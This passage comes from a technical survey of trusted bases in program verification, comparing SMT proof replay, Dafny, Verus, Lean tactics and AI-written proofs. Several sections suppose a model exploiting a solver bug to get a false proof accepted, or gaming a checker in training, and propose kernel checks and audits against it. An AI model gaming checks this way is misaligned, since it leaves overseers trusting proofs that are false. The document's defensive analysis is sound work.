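The table applies only to complete proofs. If the solver skips a step and the checker accepts the proof anyway, the solver is still in the trusted base for that step.

### Success rates, times and proof sizes

Isabelle has the best results. Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues, in *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL*, taught cvc5 to write Alethe proofs and Isabelle to rebuild them. They tested this on 5,000 goals from Isabelle libraries. These are the results when each goal came with up to 1,024 background facts:

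| | cvc5 | veriT |
|---|---|---|
| Goals solved | 2,924 | 2,607 |
| Proofs that Isabelle rebuilt | 2,906 (99.4%) | 2,560 (98.2%) |
| Average length of an Alethe proof | 270 lines | 195 lines |
| Average time to rebuild | 1.3 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

The same cvc5 proofs averaged only 110 lines in CPC. They grow when converted to Alethe because Alethe lacks some of CPC's rules. For example, a CPC proof can derive Q from P and "if P then Q" in one step, while an Alethe proof must first turn the implication into a clause. Converting the proofs takes almost no time.

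The extra length hurts more under a short time limit. Isabelle users normally call `smt` through Sledgehammer, which first tries simpler methods. In one of Isabelle's libraries, those methods left 267 goals unproved. With ten seconds for each, Isabelle proved 257 using veriT, 243 using cvc5 and 119 using Z3. *Reconstructing veriT Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2019) reports a success rate above 90% for Z3 proofs, but on a different benchmark. *Alethe* (2021) reports that adding veriT halved how often an outside prover found a proof that Isabelle couldn't import.

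lean-smt did about as well on goals from Isabelle. It completely rebuilt 2,847 of the 2,868 proofs that cvc5 produced, and 98% of the goals took less than a second to replay. It did worse on 24,817 problems from a solver competition:

| | Proofs produced | Passed the checker | Passed with no missing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| cvc5 with Ethos | 21,541 | 21,196 (98%) | 18,018 (84%) |
| cvc5 with lean-smt | 21,595 | 15,271 (71%) | 14,099 (65%) |
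| veriT with SMTCoq | 4,178 | 4,178 (100%) | 4,178 (100%) |

On most problems, lean-smt took less than ten times as long as Ethos. That slowdown seems acceptable in exchange for removing Ethos and its rule file from the trusted base. SMTCoq's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because its old version of veriT produced few proofs.

### Steps without a detailed proof

About 15% of the proofs that Ethos passed had gaps, because cvc5 had left at least one step unexplained.

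Alethe officially allows two kinds of gap. The `hole` rule can stand for any step that fits no other rule. The `lia_generic` rule states a fact about integer inequalities without justifying it, so a checker may have to search for a proof itself. Carcara can fill most of the `lia_generic` gaps in veriT's proofs by using cvc5 to generate a detailed proof. Even `la_generic` steps, which include the multipliers for a set of inequalities, are slow to check, and Lachnitt and colleagues identify them as a frequent cause of timeouts in Isabelle.

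Alethe has no rules for fixed-width integers or strings, and cvc5 cannot yet produce Alethe proofs about arrays, even though programs use all three constantly.

Z3 is the biggest problem, since Dafny and Verus rely on it. Its proofs take large steps that are hard to reconstruct, they don't cover all of its theories, and the format has little documentation. Lachnitt and colleagues add that it has known bugs which the developers don't plan to fix soon. Z3's *euf proof checker* (2022) introduced a newer kind of log. In its example, the inequalities x < y, y < z and z < x add up to a contradiction, as in `Max`. The checker for these logs can catch mistakes, but it is part of Z3, so people who don't trust Z3 have little reason to trust it.

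### Why programs are harder than lemmas

If Isabelle fails to rebuild the proof of one lemma, the user can prove it some other way. But a verified program can have thousands of proof obligations, and the solver can be removed from the trusted base only if every one of them has a checked proof. With a 98% success rate, a project with 5,000 obligations would still have 100 that depended on the solver's unchecked result. That may be fine for catching accidental errors, but a model looking for a solver bug could get a false proof accepted through just one of those 100.

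The formulas are also much larger. F\* is another language that uses Z3 for verification, and in one F\* project, DICE\*, the median query is 14 megabytes. Solvers take several seconds just to read and prepare it.

Recording proofs can slow a solver down so much that it runs out of time. Shah and colleagues measured this on 21,531 queries from real projects, with a 60-second limit on each. They also tested Sundance, their own solver, which has only 13,612 lines of code and always produces a proof.

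| Queries from | Z3 without proofs | Z3 with proofs | cvc5 with proofs | Sundance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verus, used to develop Sundance (2,576) | 99.8% | 91.8% | 88.4% | 83.0% |
| Verus, held back for testing (4,086) | 99.8% | 97.7% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Dafny (11,674) | 98.0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 73.7% |
| F\* (3,195) | 97.8% | 97.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |

Z3 proved almost a third fewer of the Dafny queries when it had to record proofs. The comparison favours Z3 without proofs, because all the projects had already passed verification with Z3. Their developers would have rewritten anything that Z3 couldn't prove, and would presumably do the same for Sundance. But the tests also left out queries that Sundance doesn't support, such as those with fixed-width integers or nonlinear arithmetic. These made up about 9% of the held-back Verus queries and 7% of the Dafny ones.

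Sundance does little simplification, which keeps the overhead of recording proofs low. Its parts communicate only by adding clauses, so its proof is a log of those clauses. *Extending DRAT to SMT* (2024) introduced the format, eDRAT, and found that cvc5 could produce it with much less overhead than cvc5's other proof formats. A set of tools called Valido verified all but one of the roughly 16,000 proofs that Sundance produced in the evaluation, and the remaining check timed out.

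This is good evidence that checking solver proofs for whole projects is practical, but Valido is a separate program and doesn't replay proofs inside a kernel, although part of the 2024 version was verified in Lean. Valido can also pass theory lemmas to other SMT solvers, which puts a solver back into the trusted base, but only for much smaller formulas.

Shah and colleagues write that program verifiers "do not check solver proofs", and nobody appears to have replayed the obligations of a real Dafny, Boogie, F\* or Verus project inside a kernel. Isabelle now has a command that could be a start, `check_smt`, which reads any SMT-LIB file along with an Alethe proof and rebuilds the proof. But many Verus queries use data types such as lists, which Alethe doesn't cover. Users would also have to trust the code that reads the SMT-LIB file, because a misread file would change the statement that Isabelle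 proves. The ordinary `smt` method avoids this risk because the kernel already has the goal, so a mistake in translation can only make the proof fail.

When Verus moved from Z3 4.12.5 to 4.16.0, proofs broke in its standard library, its tests and six other projects. A stored proof would remain valid after such an update, since checking it doesn't involve running the solver, but a program edit that changed the formula would require a new proof. Replay code depends on the solver's proof format, although Isabelle users can now support many new simplification rules by registering a lemma for each.

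*Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) describes QuerySMT, a Lean tactic that uses hints from a proof by the solver cvc5 to write an ordinary Lean proof script. Lean can then check the script without running cvc5 again.

### Using the solver only for hints

The closest thing to a replay test on program verification uses programs written in Lean. *crush* (He, Zhang and Gupta, 2026) presents a tactic that sends Lean goals to cvc5 and tries to turn the answers into kernel-checked proofs. The paper tests the tactic on 754 verification conditions. Two thirds of these came from Velvet, the Dafny-style verifier built on Loom, and most of the others came from two more Loom-based verifiers.

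| Method | Conditions proved | Does the kernel check the proof? |
|---|---|---|
| crush, trusting cvc5 | 709 | No |
| crush, all methods | 693 | Yes |
| `grind` | 641 | Yes |
| lean-auto, trusting a solver | 622 | No |
| lean-smt | 431 | Yes |
| Duper, a prover written in Lean | 413 | Yes |
| crush, step-by-step replay only | 241 | Yes |

Replay on its own did worst, failing on 432 conditions that cvc5 had solved. In 431 of those cases, cvc5 could not write the proof in Alethe format, often because the condition involved arrays.

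Most of crush's success came from a simpler method. Besides a proof, a solver can report which assumptions it needed for the contradiction, usually a small part of the whole list. crush passes only those assumptions to Lean's tactics, which search for a new proof. cvc5 has then done the hard part, finding the relevant assumptions, and its own reasoning no longer needs to be checkable. With both methods together, crush lost only 16 of the 709 conditions by requiring a kernel-checked proof.

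The kernel check also protects against mistakes in crush. Users can specify how crush represents their own types for the solver, for example a Lean map as an SMT array, and crush doesn't check that the two behave alike. A wrong choice could lead crush to accept a false theorem if it accepts the solver's answer without a proof, whereas the attempt fails if the kernel has to check a proof.

These results are encouraging, but the verification conditions are probably easier than those of a large Dafny project. Many took less than a second, and `grind` proved 85% of them with no external solver.

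### Grind

`grind`, added to Lean in August 2025, uses many of the same methods as an SMT solver but works directly on Lean terms. It tracks which terms are equal, uses patterns like Dafny's triggers to apply "for all" statements, splits into cases when necessary, and has built-in procedures for linear integer arithmetic and polynomial equations. Each of these methods produces part of an ordinary Lean proof. `by grind` can replace the whole proof term in the earlier Lean theorem about `Max`.

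`grind` adds nothing to the trusted base, and there is no proof format to keep up with. The Lean Language Reference lists a bug, fixed in version 4.34.0, that made `grind` produce a proof the kernel rejected. A similar bug in Z3 could have made Dafny accept an incorrect program.

`grind` is also fast. On the 435 Velvet conditions that both tools proved, it averaged 26 milliseconds, while crush averaged 461. But crush proved 61 of the 754 conditions that `grind` missed, and `grind` proved only nine that crush missed. It makes sense to try `grind` first and send the conditions it can't prove to a solver.

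Since version 4.34.0, `grind` can also work with `bv_decide`. Suppose d equals the bitwise "or" of a and b, and a goal contains both g(d) and g(a or b) for some unknown function g. On its own, `bv_decide` treats these two terms as unrelated and reports a false counterexample. `bv_decide` can finish the proof when it runs inside `grind`, which has already worked out that the terms are equal.

### What replay cannot check about the front end

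Replay shows that a formula is true, but not that it is the right one for the program. Laurel's translator produced a true formula for an incorrect method, and a kernel would have accepted a proof of that formula. A kernel would also accept a proof that relied on a false background axiom.

The front-end certificates of Parthasarathy and colleagues have the opposite gap. Both kinds of proof can be expressed in Isabelle, so in principle someone could combine them into one theorem about the original program, which would remove the need to trust either the front end or the solver. Velvet doesn't need this step because a condition proved by `grind` or crush is already part of a single Lean proof about the program.

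## Whether SMT automation is worth a larger trusted base

Leonardo de Moura, who created both Z3 and Lean, now argues against relying on verifiers built on Z3. In March 2026 he wrote that each layer of such a tool is another place where it can fail silently. Dafny's layers are its translator, Boogie and Z3. Lean's developers put it more bluntly in slides from a June 2026 talk: "Dafny has a vast TCB" (trusted computing base).

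The slides also include an older complaint about Z3, unrelated to soundness. Z3 caught thousands of defects at Microsoft, but when people used it to verify whole programs, a minor edit to the code could break a proof. De Moura started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic proof search with proofs that people guide. He has an obvious interest in Lean's success, though few people know Z3's weaknesses better.

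### The case for Dafny and Verus

Dafny's developers are more worried about software that nobody verifies. In *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), they point out that the correctness proofs for CompCert, the C compiler verified in Rocq, have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. Dafny's solver automates most of that proof work, but they concede that users still have to write annotations, which most programmers have never learned to do. They propose a tool, dafny-annotator, in which a language model writes the annotations and the solver does the rest of the proof.

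The annotations can be very short. Ma and colleagues trained models on 500 tasks from Python projects, using the verifier Nagini. The median specification had 117 lines, yet 243 of the 500 reference proofs contained no annotations, because Nagini had proved those programs from the code and specification alone. Ma and colleagues also show a linear search that needs two loop invariants in Dafny. One states that the position stays within the array, and the other states that no earlier element equals the target value.

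These tools are also used on systems code. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) lists IronFleet (distributed systems) and VeriBetrKV (storage) among the projects that used Dafny, and a widely used elliptic-curve library among those that used Verus.

*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes one of the largest projects written in Dafny, the engine that decides whether to grant requests to Amazon's cloud services. The team compiled the engine to readable Java and checked its behaviour against 10¹⁵ production samples before deploying it. That check could also expose a compiler bug, or a false proof that led to wrong decisions on ordinary requests. For an honest team with that much test data, removing Z3 from the trusted base would probably add little assurance.

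### Proof length and checking time

Published figures give a rough idea of how much proof each approach needs.

| Project | Tool | What people or models wrote |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Isabelle | 10 to 23 lines of proof per line of C |
| CompCert | Rocq | 8 lines of proof per line of compiler |
| A compiled open-source library, with a model as author | Rocq | About 33 lines of proof per machine instruction |
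| 243 of the 500 Python tasks | Nagini | No annotations |

The range for seL4 comes from two counts. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, while He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, give "over 100K" for about 10,000. The projects also proved very different things, since the seL4 proofs establish that an operating system kernel does what its specification requires, while the proofs about compiled libraries mainly rule out crashes. Still, these differences probably don't fully account for a gap this wide, which is the best argument for the solver.

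The gap in checking time is closing. Lean's developers admit that generating verification conditions inside proof assistants "has not scaled so far". They illustrate the problem with a program that reads a number b, sets a to b, then repeats two assignments:

```
a := a + a
a := a - b
```

Each repetition leaves `a` unchanged, so the proof ought to be easy. But in Lean's standard tactic framework, the time grows faster than the number of repetitions. In a new framework, SymM, the time grows in proportion to the number of repetitions, for up to 1,000 of them. Velvet, the Dafny-style verifier inside Lean, used to take about three times as long as Dafny. After an intern moved it to SymM, it was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks. These are preliminary results from Lean's own developers, but they suggest that much of Dafny's speed advantage came from engineering rather than from trusting Z3.

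### When models write the proofs

Kleppmann expects models to change the economics of verification. If a model can write 23 lines of proof for each line of code, the ratio no longer matters much. He also argues that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because a small checker will reject it. He calls it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past such a checker, which looks too confident after the kernel bugs of 2026. His point about the effort of writing proofs has held up better. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote its 13-million-line proof in 11 days.

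Automation is still valuable because long proofs cost money to generate and take time to check. At ten tokens per line, which is only a guess, a 600,000-line proof would take six million tokens, not counting failed attempts. Such a proof may be acceptable for a finished library, but a programmer who changes a function twenty times in an afternoon needs an answer within seconds each time.

A solver is also good at rejecting wrong code. When `Max` returns the smaller number, Z3's counterexample shows the author the mistake at once. A model's failure to find a proof gives much less information, because the theorem may be true but difficult to prove. Ma and colleagues also relied on the verifier's feedback about failed attempts to give partial credit in training.

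He, Li and colleagues combined models with automation in Isabelle and proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a test set from seL4. The model proposes one proof step at a time, while Nitpick and QuickCheck look for counterexamples and discard any state that cannot lead to a proof. If the search stalls, Sledgehammer tries to complete the proof with outside provers. The system did much better than Sledgehammer alone. In a separate example, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 failed to prove a theorem that takes a person three steps. Those models are about a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

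Lean's developers don't expect models to replace automation either. They argue in their slides that better tactics shorten proofs and so make AI provers more powerful. They built `grind` and SymM for that reason.

None of these benefits requires anyone to trust the solver, because people or a kernel can check what it suggests. Trust in the solver matters only when someone accepts its answer of "unsatisfiable" without checking it. There is less reason to do so when models can write proofs with little effort, but this doesn't weaken the case for using solvers.

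Finding loop invariants is an important part of the work, and someone has to do it in Dafny as much as in Lean.

### Cedar's move from Dafny to Lean

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon for writing rules about who may do what in an application. Its production code is in Rust. Its developers also maintain a formal model of Cedar, prove theorems about the model, and test the Rust code against it before each release.

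Cedar's developers wrote their first model in Dafny because it was fairly easy to use and could prove basic security properties automatically. They later proposed a move to Lean as "better suited for meta-theory proofs", meaning proofs about the Cedar language itself. Their main example was the soundness of Cedar's validator, which requires every policy the validator accepts to evaluate to true or false. Proofs like this usually use induction over every form a policy can take, and SMT solvers need a lot of help with induction. The developers retired the Dafny model in March 2024.

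AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* describes building the Lean model and proving its main properties in six months. De Moura (2025) quotes the team's praise for Lean's programming language, fast proof checker and runtime. These reasons mostly concern convenience and fit, and would apply even if Dafny had no soundness bugs. Cedar's move from Dafny to Lean therefore supports de Moura's argument about silent failure less than it might seem to.

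Lean had drawbacks too. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the Rust code represents Cedar values with sets and maps that can contain further values, which Lean's standard sets and maps do not allow. The Lean proofs also cover the Lean model, not the Rust program. Cedar's parser, which has 4,114 lines of production code, has no Lean model.

Cedar also kept a solver for questions that users ask about their own policies, such as whether one set of policies allows everything that another allows. In the slides *Lean* (2026), de Moura explains that the team proved its method for answering these questions correct, but that "SMT encoder and solver are trusted". This seems a sensible compromise, because the theorems about Cedar itself justify months of work, but a user with a new policy wants a quick answer and won't write a proof.

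### From Rust to Lean

The company Runtime Verification connects Lean to production code differently. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translate Rust functions into Lean, state theorems about the translations, and have people and AI provers write the proofs. They applied this to cryptographic code for zero-knowledge virtual machines, which let someone prove that a program ran correctly without others having to rerun it.

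One of the functions sets how far to shrink a problem in each round of a protocol by returning the smallest of up to three limits. In February 2026, Aleph, an AI prover from the company Logical Intelligence, proved that the result never exceeds the first limit, and that it never exceeds the second when the optional third is absent. Aleph also identified one assumption as unnecessary for the first theorem. However, a function that always returned 0 would satisfy both theorems, and four other planned theorems about the actual function were unfinished when the report appeared. The AI provers did well on case splits and simple arithmetic, while people still had to find loop invariants and choose how to model outside code.

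Klaus and colleagues write that Lean's kernel checks every proof, "so AI output cannot compromise soundness". But the kernel only checks proofs about the translation, so if the translator changes what a function does, the kernel may correctly accept a theorem about a different function.

The team used two translation routes. Charon and Aeneas rely on the guarantees of Rust's borrow checker, as Verus does. These tools could not translate one generic function from the library Plonky3, so the team rewrote its mathematical core by hand for 64-bit integers and proved that this version does not overflow and computes the right formula. The team describes it as equivalent to the production code, but the Lean theorem does not prove that. Runtime Verification's later work, *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*, ties such rewritten pieces to the original with assertions that the compiler checks, which should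 catch some mismatches.

The other translator, Hax, has known gaps. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) examined its 35 translation phases and built five exploits against cryptographic algorithms. In each, the Rust code compiled, passed its tests and went through Hax without a warning, yet had a security flaw that the verification did not reveal. Some exploits relied on a translation that behaved differently from the Rust code. Others used operations that Hax assumed to be correct, or inserted unproved facts. Kobeissi studied Hax's translation into F\*, not the newer Lean version, and Klaus and colleagues kept to simple functions for which they consider Hax reliable. A model that writes its own Rust code might not keep to such functions.

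The kernel checks everything, with an exception for a 32-bit addition routine. The team used `bv_decide` there, so that proof also relies on native evaluation.

Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a larger project that uses Aeneas and Lean for the company's core cryptographic library. Its first releases cover the hash function SHA-3 and the post-quantum standard ML-KEM, and AI agents write some of the proofs. An approach with a trusted translator can be useful in production, but its users shouldn't describe the Lean kernel as their whole trusted base.

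### Proving compiled code

Another option is to skip the source language and prove properties of the compiled code directly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs that Claude produced, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the proofs total 180 million lines.

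The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests. Software turned each test into a formal specification, and Claude proved that the compiled test program would finish normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that this rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. A decompression library that returned the wrong data without crashing could still pass if the test contained no assertion about the result.

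OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, reports that Claude wrote the library proofs in Rocq and that they cover programs compiled for RISC-V processors. The proof for a program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines. The work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat.

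The trusted base for these proofs includes Rocq's kernel, the formal model of RISC-V and Linux, and the conversion of tests into specifications. It excludes the C compiler because the proofs are about the compiler's output. But most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, so they use different compiled code. To apply the result to their own copy, they have to trust that their compiler preserved the behaviour. The proofs don't cover multithreading, dynamic linking or faulty hardware.

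The same project used Verus for a new interpreter, written in Rust, for part of Python. Claude proved that the interpreter matches a formal account of the behavior of CPython, Python's standard implementation. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both, and 99.95% gave the same result. OpenNET describes the roughly 850 differences as known edge cases. The trusted base for this proof includes Z3 and the rest of Verus. Anthropic and Theorem therefore used a kernel for existing binaries and solver automation for new Rust code.

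Other groups are also proving properties of machine code. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of the unmodified code behind the Signal messaging protocol. Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and Arm machine-code semantics. That is more than even the higher estimate for the length of Lean's kernel. For x86, Leip (2026) argues in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that a model of the processor is smaller than a full model of a source language, and that there is no need to trust a compiler.

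### Comparing the whole stack

The table leaves out the specification and the hardware, which belong to the trusted base in every case.

| Route | From program to logic | Accepting the proof | From verified program to running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verus | Rust's front end and borrow checker, VIR, AIR, library axioms | Z3 | Rust compiler |
| Rust translated to Lean | Rust's front end and borrow checker, Aeneas or Hax, models of library code, any hand-written replacement | Lean's kernel | Rust compiler |
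| Program written in Lean | Lean's front end, unless someone inspects the stored theorem | Lean's kernel | Lean's compiler and runtime, C compiler |
| Compiled program | Model of the processor and operating system | Kernel of Rocq or Lean | Nothing more, for that exact program |

Translating Rust to Lean removes Z3, the largest item by line count, but leaves a translator that can make the same kinds of mistake as Verus's front end. If someone also rewrites the function by hand, the trusted base may well be larger than Verus's, because Verus verifies the same source text that the Rust compiler receives. A reader of *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* suggests writing the software in Lean from the start, so that only Lean's compiler can introduce a mismatch. That is a good option for new code if Lean's runtime is acceptable.

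An audit of another Lean project shows where such proofs go wrong in practice. The company Succinct had announced proofs for 62 instructions of its RISC-V virtual machine. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found complete, correct proofs for 51. The other 11 had these problems:

- One theorem assumed that the same value was both 0 and 1, because of a copying mistake. It was therefore true but useless.
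- One theorem assumed away inputs that the RISC-V standard allows. On those inputs, the virtual machine's prover crashed.
- Three instructions had no theorem.
- Six theorems depended on unfinished proofs. Four of them also compared the instruction with the wrong one, such as loading one byte instead of two.

None of these problems came from a bug in Lean's kernel, and replacing Lean with Dafny would not have prevented them. A standard test suite revealed the crash, and an audit using a language model revealed the contradictory assumptions and the wrong comparisons.

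Unverified code around the verified parts can matter as much as the solver. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries whose makers had advertised formal verification. Nine were in code that the proofs did not cover, and one of those caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum protocol. A team with a limited budget may gain more by extending its proofs to such code than by replacing the solver.

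### Choosing by author

Whether SMT automation is worth a larger trusted base depends mainly on who writes the proof and whether anybody reads it. An honest author is unlikely to hit a soundness bug by accident and is usually glad when a reviewer finds a mistake. The same can be largely true of a capable model with careful reviewers. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the team never caught Claude taking shortcuts. The mistakes they found were in the definitions and statements they had to trust, and they found most of them only after building a tool that made these definitions and statements easier to read.

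The case for a kernel is stronger when nobody reviews the output, because a rare false proof becomes more likely as the theorem gets harder and the model makes more attempts. The model can still use an SMT solver to find counterexamples, select useful facts and suggest proof steps, then submit a proof for the kernel to check. Sledgehammer, crush and `grind` already make this practical for many goals, although replaying solver proofs is still difficult for large Dafny projects.

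The same arrangement could make strict checking practical in training. Suppose a fast check takes a fraction of a second and comparator takes 20 seconds. If only one attempt in 100 passes the fast check, sending just those attempts to comparator adds an average of 0.2 seconds per attempt. Rechecking every success adds the least time on hard problems, where false proofs are the greater worry. On easy problems more attempts pass, so the added time rises, but a developer could recheck a random sample of the successes.

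| Situation | Reasonable choice | Role of the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Honest author, with review | Dafny or Verus if it suits the code, plus tests of the compiled program. Lean if the theorems need long inductions or a lot of mathematics. | It can give the final answer. |
| Model output that nobody has reviewed | A fixed, trusted specification and a proof that a kernel accepts, with comparator and a second kernel for Lean. Any translator needs its own tests. | It helps with the search, but the kernel decides. |
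| Model in training against the checker | A fast check and an audit for every attempt, then a kernel check before a success earns its reward. Sampling is reasonable on easy problems. | It rejects bad attempts and gives feedback, but cannot approve a proof alone. |

Some teams must use Dafny or Verus even when a model writes the code and nobody reads the proof. They can keep the specification fixed, ban unproved assumptions and test the compiled program heavily. With those precautions, a successful verification is still much better evidence than ordinary tests alone, but it should not be the only safeguard where one wrong program could do serious harm.
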